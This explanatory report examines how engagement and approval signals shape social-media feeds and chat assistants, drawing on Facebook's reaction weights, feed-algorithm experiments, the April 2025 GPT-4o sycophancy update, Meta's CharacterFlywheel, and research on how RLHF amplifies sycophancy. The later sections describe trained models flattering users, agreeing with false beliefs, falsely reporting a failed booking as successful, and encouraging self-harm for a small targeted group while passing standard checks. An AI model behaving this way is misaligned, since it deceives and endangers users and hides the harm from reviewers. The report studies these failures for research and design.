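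*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists a like at 1 point, a reshare at 5 and a comment at 15 to 30, depending on its length. The values for reshares and comments date from January 2018. The list does not distinguish friendly comments from angry ones. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that publishers' most divisive posts were spreading best (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). One BuzzFeed post about things that white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 points each, those comments would count as much as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care had trouble getting seen.

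Facebook made a similar mistake with emoji reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 it counted each one as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The reasoning, quoted by Nieman Lab (2021), was that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed that the post had made a stronger impression. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post's headline for suggesting that Facebook singled out anger, when all the reactions had the same weight. Giving them equal weight was the problem, because a strong impression can be a bad one.

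In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to that of four likes. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, and the company eventually cut the weight to zero, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

### What engagement ranking shows people

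Critics of engagement ranking often combine three claims: that it changes what people see, that people value the result less, and that it harms them. The first is the easiest to test, because it only requires comparing an engagement-ranked feed with another feed for the same person.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that hid the page while collecting the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline. At the same moment, the team collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Usually, about two tweets appeared in both sets.

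Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed their opinion of people on the left and right. People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total.

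The table shows the average difference between the two timelines, in standard deviations of participants' average answers about their chronological timelines. The rows limited to political tweets use the standard deviation for all tweets.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
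| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the averages follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the typical engagement timeline was angrier than 68% of chronological ones. Non-political tweets counted as zero for hostility, so a timeline's hostility score could rise because it had more political tweets or because its political tweets were more hostile.

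Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, and all the significant results remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead. However, the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Comparing each person's two timelines removes some of the effect of their choice of accounts, which earlier studies had left in. If someone follows angry people, both timelines will contain angry tweets. But the algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors may learn to write what it promotes. The audit could therefore understate the total effect of engagement ranking.

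Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, similarly compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023, collecting up to 100 posts from each participant's version of each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, while those from political activists appeared 27% more often and those from entertainment accounts 22% more often. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often.

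There is therefore strong evidence that Twitter's ranking changed what people saw and favoured angry and partisan posts. It's less clear how much of this came from the engagement predictions. Both studies compared the company's whole algorithm with a chronological list, and the algorithm also added posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. An experiment that changed only the weights on likes and replies would separate these causes.

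### Whether people value the result less

For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm to those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

In Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so judged by that measure alone it was a clear success. The survey answers are also an imperfect measure of value, since people may say what they feel they ought to want.

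Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from these answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the engagement timeline, and its readers felt happier. Some of the improvement in mood probably came from the way the tweets were chosen, because someone who has just enjoyed a tweet is likely to say they want more like it.

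The ranking reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. It reduced partisanship mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ detectably between this ranking and the engagement timeline.

Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided much of this. The timeline then had far less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. With only three possible scores, many tweets probably tie, so the tie-breaking rule can make a large difference. The test also used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from political opponents, which users might welcome.

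*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested other rankings on feeds that people were actually using. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the first 30 to 50 posts that people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 participants. The team randomly assigned 2,729 of them to keep the normal ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives:

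- One ranking moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones that contradicted common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
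- "Add News" inserted articles on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

On average, the five rankings slightly worsened people's reports of their recent experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused the largest declines, 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations, while the ranking that also moved down insults had no significant effect. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes may have replaced posts that people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. These results suggest that replacing engagement ranking with a well-meant alternative doesn't always make users happier. But the researchers designed the alternatives mainly to reduce political hostility or inform people, so a ranking designed to please users might have done better.

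The effect on time spent varied by platform. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that its normal ranking did not maximise time spent, at least on desktop computers. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing, so the study can't show how total use would change.

Evidence on whether toxic content increases engagement is mixed. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) describes a browser-extension study of this question, and Stray and colleagues cite field evidence that toxic posts cause people to engage more. But four of their five rankings increased time spent on X, including the one that moved toxic posts down.

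### Whether engagement ranking harms people

Most experiments on the harms of ranking have measured political attitudes, especially affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. The feed results appeared in 2023 and the advertising results in 2025. According to Stray and colleagues, none of the changes had a detectable effect on polarization. The chronological feed did reduce engagement and substantially change the political content people saw, so a large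 change in ranking can leave attitudes unchanged over the three months or less that the researchers measured.

These results have several possible explanations. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiments changed only what participants saw, so other people posting on the platform could keep writing for the old ranking. A chronological feed can also remove some hostile posts while adding others. Gauthier and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on what happened when they switched X's algorithm on as well as off.

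Researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching in each direction separately, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
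|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the effects of switching the algorithm on, in the first two rows, were statistically significant. People who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinions. The p-value for switching it off implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect on political views, whereas a full reversal would have been −0.12.

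This may be because people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Those who switched it on began following more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained more conservative posts too. If participants in the Facebook experiment had already found accounts to follow this way, returning them to a chronological feed would not have undone the algorithm's earlier influence.

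This is plausible, but the effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen a chronological feed and were slightly older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways that the survey missed. A change in political opinion is not necessarily a harm, since someone who moves to the right after reading new arguments may consider themselves better informed.

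*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) tested a more targeted change. A language model identified political posts on X that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. The study, run in the summer of 2024, had three days of normal use followed by a week of changed feeds.

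In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In another with 529 people, it added such posts and raised the number people saw by 23%.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
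| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.2 degrees (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 degrees (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger while browsing, out of 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while browsing, out of 100 | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected, and most participants noticed no change in their experience of X. That makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as removing most of them, which is odd. Adding a post may affect people more than removing one, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could also be chance. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the study, so they probably faded quickly.

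Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule out large changes. When they reduced hostile posts, people reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and even this 38% drop was not statistically significant. A company worried about losing engagement would need a much larger sample before deciding the change was safe.

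The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran for much longer. On average, its five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that trend. The shift is still small for any one person, and part of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other.

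Two rankings individually reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. Add News reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and the ranking that moved up constructive posts and moved down insults reduced it by 0.042. But Add News was also one of the two rankings that most worsened people's experience of social media. A developer who wanted to reduce hostility and please users would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and couldn't determine that from clicks or satisfaction surveys.

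The evidence for these benefits is fairly weak. The team had planned to test ten main outcomes. If none had changed, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce an average of one false positive in every two such studies. The effect on polarization was significant at that level, but the team found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

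Evidence that engagement ranking makes users themselves worse off is weaker still. The audit and the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues show that hostile posts make people angrier and sadder at the time. Over longer periods, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on life satisfaction, and Stray and colleagues found none on well-being. These studies could have missed small effects, or serious effects on a few people. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, but it is weak evidence about ranking because participants gave up the whole platform.

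Each of these experiments either changed the feeds of at most a few thousand of a platform's many millions of users or measured only the participants' own responses. Changing the feed for everyone could have larger effects, because creators would adapt. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization further, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever scores as constructive under the new ranking. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in some countries but not in others.

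## What happened when chat assistants were trained on user approval

A chat assistant writes its own content, so training it on a reward changes its replies directly. Creators on a feed, by contrast, have to work out what the ranking rewards before they can supply more of it. OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they trained assistants on their own users' approval. Researchers have since studied how the reward comes to favor agreement and how agreeable replies affect the people who read them.

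### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI later wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

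The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the assistant's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how such changes can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.12 points towards flattery. With one change the honest reply still leads by 0.18, and with two by 0.06. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. A team that tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. Assigning a share of the blame to the thumbs ratings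 would also make little sense, because leaving out any one of the three changes would have prevented the failure.

OpenAI does not establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two, and it reports no such test. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But it also describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. If OpenAI had already been using these ratings in some form without a comparable failure, their weight and the other changes mattered more than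 their presence.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations before launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

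The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. Training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a good thumbs score mainly showed that the training had worked. The model would have scored well whether its replies helped people or only pleased them. The testers' impressions were few and vague, but the testers were judging the model by something other than the reward.

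That doesn't mean testers' doubts should usually stop a launch. Companies publish accounts of launches that went wrong, but not of the times when a tester felt uneasy and the model turned out to be fine.

### Meta's character chatbots

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (March 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight by the following spring. The declared goal was engagement. Trained annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied most of the reward. Smaller models predicted what real users would do, such as continuing the chat within ten minutes or reacting with a thumbs-up.

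Meta judged each version by two measures from a one-week A/B test. Engagement breadth is the average share of the week's days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active that week.

Depth can rise even if no user sends more messages. If half of 100 users send 2 messages in the week and the other half send 20, the average is 11. If a new version then drives away 25 of the light users, the remaining 75 average 14 messages, and depth rises by 27%. Breadth would fall, so it helps to read the two measures together.

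The table shows the eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Meta calculated it on conversations from real users and on those from internal testing.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, real users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
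| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and version 13 had the largest in depth, 19.4%. Each measure rose in seven of the eight tests, but only six versions improved on both. Some of the gains had little to do with rewards. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and in a separate comparison this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as version 9 gained overall.

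Version 12 had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on real users' conversations, yet breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%. Meta attributes this to overoptimisation, meaning that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The fall in depth is barely distinguishable from zero, but it is clearer that Version 12 improved neither measure despite its high win rate.

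After this, Meta decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and that a wide gap between the two win rates should count as a warning. The table gives the 65% limit little support. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful, and both were above 65% on real users' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* nevertheless credits versions 13 to 15 with keeping to the limit. The gap works better as a warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other. But version 12 was the only failure, so almost anything unusual about it would look like a good warning sign.

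Meta's reward models also aged quickly, which is another reason to take small steps. One model, trained on data up to mid-November 2024, picked the annotators' preferred reply in 63% of pairs from that month's live chats. On pairs from late December, its accuracy was only 55%, where chance would give 50%. Training on the new batch raised the figure to 67%. A developer who keeps optimising against an old reward model will therefore soon be relying on scores that are a poor guide to preferences in current conversations.

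### Four biases in user signals

Meta also tested whether its predictions of user behaviour could serve as rewards. In a small study, predictions of whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up mostly matched the annotators' reward model on which version was better. The team still concluded that four biases made the predictions unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning.

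| Bias | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip the thumb on a clarifying question and press it on the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
| Ending bias | Press the thumb as the chat ends, when flattery and thanks are common | To prefer thanks, good wishes and flattery |
| Uneven rates | Give thumbs at very different rates in, say, romantic role-play and image requests | To recognise the kind of chat |
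| Confounding context | Rate a reply according to how the chat has gone so far | To score the mood of earlier messages |

The first two biases push an assistant towards particular bad replies. Suppose a traveller asks whether she needs a visa, and the assistant first asks which passport she holds. That question gets no reward, even though the right answer depends on her passport, while a reply listing the rules for thirty countries may get a thumbs-up. Ending bias made Meta's other assistant say "bye" so often. *CharacterFlywheel* likens this bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, though OpenAI's account does not mention the ends of conversations.

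The other two biases mostly make the reward less informative, because the replies being compared all follow the same kind of chat with the same earlier mood. The small score differences that remain may be largely error, and reinforcement learning will optimize for error as readily as for real improvement.

Meta kept the predictions for rejection sampling, a gentler method in which a model writes several replies to a real user's message and the developers keep the highest-scoring one as an example for later training. This selects among replies the model already writes, while reinforcement learning repeatedly scores and trains on replies the model has just learned to write. Here *CharacterFlywheel* gives the limit on win rates as 70%, looser than the 65% it gives elsewhere. It cites version 12 as a reason for keeping user predictions out of reinforcement learning, but does not say outright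 that version 12 had used them there.

An experiment with emojis suggests that rewards don't cause every change in a model's behavior during training. Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly raise a score. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Meta concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. But replies with an excited tone might have received higher scores, and the model might have used more emojis as its tone became more excited. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

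All of these results concern engagement, and *CharacterFlywheel* reports no measure of benefit. Some of the other changes it reports probably did matter to users, such as the fall from 26.6% to 5.8% in the share of replies that broke a character's instructions. The rise in replies with positive sentiment, from 47% to 63% by version 8, is harder to interpret. Meta counts it as an improvement, but flattery is also positive. None of the paper's listed response measures would detect a reply that agrees with a user's false belief. The 19.4% gain in depth may have come from people who enjoyed their chats more, or from people who found it harder to stop.

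### What people preferred and what it did to them

Testing whether approval diverges from benefit requires measuring both in the same people. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026 after an earlier preprint.

They began by measuring how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the team tested them on three collections of text:

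- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and where readers had decided that they had, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

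The paper's headline finding, based on these, is that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do. The figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the team had chosen only posts whose writers the readers found at fault, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The rates for the advice requests and harmful acts also leave out every reply that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests counted, and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. An endorsement rate of 47% for harmful acts is therefore a share of the replies that took a clear side, not of all replies. Cheng and colleagues also counted the unclear replies in other ways, and they report in the preprint that the models still endorsed far more than humans did. They ran the tests between March and August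 2025, so the figures may not hold for the models people use now.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones, in the first experiment with imagined disputes and in the live chats.

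| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

A developer who chose between the versions by quality ratings or intention to return would have picked the sycophantic one. People also trusted it more and often described it as fair or objective. Those who thought their adviser was more objective were affected more strongly. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

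Participants who knew that a reply came from a machine rated it lower than those who believed a human had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. A warm, chatty style made no difference to judgement either, so a developer could not fix the problem by making the assistant sound more formal.

The main weakness of the experiments is that nobody talked to a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often read neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, some of the difference between the effects of the sycophantic and critical assistants may come from the critical one making people feel guiltier than they should. People may also have preferred the sycophantic assistant partly because they disliked being scolded. A tactful assistant that agreed where it could and objected where it had to might have been rated as highly as the sycophantic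 one.

It is also uncertain how often the live chats left people worse off. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side of each, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if one accepts the Reddit readers as judges, but nobody had a real friendship at stake. In every case the team measured what people intended just after reading, and did not find out who apologised later.

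### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

A 9% difference in ratings seems too small to change an assistant's whole manner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can enlarge it. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, this problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each reply by

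e^(s × reward)

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here s is the optimisation strength, which grows as the penalty weakens.

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and every possible reply either agrees with it or corrects it. If all the agreeable replies earn the same reward, and all the corrections earn the same lower reward, the rescaling affects both groups equally. It therefore cancels out of the odds:

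new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(s × reward gap)

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. A reward gap of 0.5 and an optimisation strength of 2 multiply those odds by e¹ = 2.72. The new odds are 1.16, or a probability of 54%.

| Optimisation strength | Agreement earns 0.5 more | Correction earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
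| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 between an agreeable reply and a correction means that people choose the agreeable reply 62% of the time, which doesn't require raters who are easily flattered. Balancing the raters' political views doesn't help either, because the reward can still favour agreeing with whatever the user has just said. The model then learns to agree with users on both the left and the right.

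The effect also depends on how often the model agrees with the false belief before training. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises this to 2.7%, a smaller shift than in a model that was unsure to begin with.

Real rewards vary within each group, and the exponential gives the highest ones extra weight. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeable replies get 0.8 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, get 3. The average agreeable reply gets 0.91, less than a correction. At a strength of 0.1, agreement falls from 30% to 29.8%. At a strength of 2, it rises to 59% because the charming replies now have much more weight. A developer who checked a lightly trained version for sycophancy would have seen no sign of this increase.

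Raters' preferences can also mislead in the other direction. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the average log-odds of choosing the agreeable reply over the correction. If people choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous, the average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11. Corrections therefore earn a slightly higher reward, although most people preferred the agreeable reply in nine of the ten comparisons.

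Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took questions with known answers and added a mistaken belief, in words such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

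For the other 60% to 70% of questions, replies that corrected the user scored higher. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many replies, sycophancy rose on the first set of questions and fell on the second, as the theory predicts. The same model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

This suggests that sycophancy can rise sharply on some questions even when the average score falls. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 0.5 on 35% of questions and correction by 0.5 on the rest, and the model initially agrees with 30% of users' mistakes in both groups. At a strength of 2, the overall rate falls slightly, to 28%, but the rate on the first group rises to more than half.

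The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the test used replies that a model had written on instruction. The public reward models are also weak evidence about thumbs ratings in a product. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate replies to their own questions favour agreement more than independent annotators do, because they share the mistake that the reply agrees with. If so, thumbs ratings from users would be a riskier source than paid comparisons. This is a plausible conjecture, which a developer could test by having both groups rate the same replies.

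### When only a few users reward bad replies

The same formula applies to each conversation separately, so even a tiny group of users can shape the replies it receives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated their satisfaction with each conversation. The researchers marked the highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process over several rounds. The conversations covered four kinds of use: emotional support, advice on a risky choice, political questions and help with a booking.

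Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the booking failed with an error the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for harming themselves or others.

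At first, every simulated user in the support conversations rewarded such encouragement, which is unrealistic. So Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with two kinds of user, only one of which rewarded it. Even when that kind made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else normally.

This behaviour would be hard to find in a product. If every conversation with 2% of users went badly, a reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no bad ones. In an A/B test, the harmful version would look slightly better. If approval among those users rose from 50% to 100% and stayed the same among everyone else, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. The manipulative models in the experiment often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic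 language.

These results apply to real assistants only to the extent that the simulated users resemble real ones. Language models decided what pleased the users, following the researchers' descriptions, and the vulnerable users' background text hinted at their dependence. Williams and colleagues call the set-up for risky choices unrealistic, because it gave users a good experience whenever they took the harmful option. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn to find and exploit users' approval of harmful behavior when that approval exists and the model can tell who gives it. It doesn't estimate how many people would give such approval, and it used a small model from 2024, which is a poor guide to how subtly a current model would do this.

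Evidence from real people supports parts of the argument. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. The high ratings for potentially distorting conversations on Claude.ai are also consistent with it, but they don't show whether an assistant trained on them would learn to treat some users differently.

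## Building an objective closer to benefit

Developers who distrust clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can still use user feedback. They can ask users a better question, ask it later, or limit how much approval adds to the reward. A survey is the easiest option to try because it requires little change to the product.

### Ranking by predicted survey answers

The researchers who re-ranked Twitter timelines by what people said they wanted had users' answers about every tweet. A platform has answers for only a tiny share of what it shows, so it trains a model to predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook does this for its short videos.

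Each day the app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. The team reduces the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for who saw the survey and who replied. A small model learns to predict the yes or no answer. Its inputs include the probabilities of likes, shares and other actions that the main ranking model already calculates, so it mostly has to learn which mix of predicted actions goes with a yes. The team adds this prediction to the ranking formula as a term.

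| | Old rule for guessing interests | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Correct when it predicted a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches, so guessing "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model had been trained to predict answers to the same kind of question, so the rise in ratings mainly shows that the training worked. Videos that match someone's interests can also be harmful, as when a person with an eating disorder watches videos about extreme diets.

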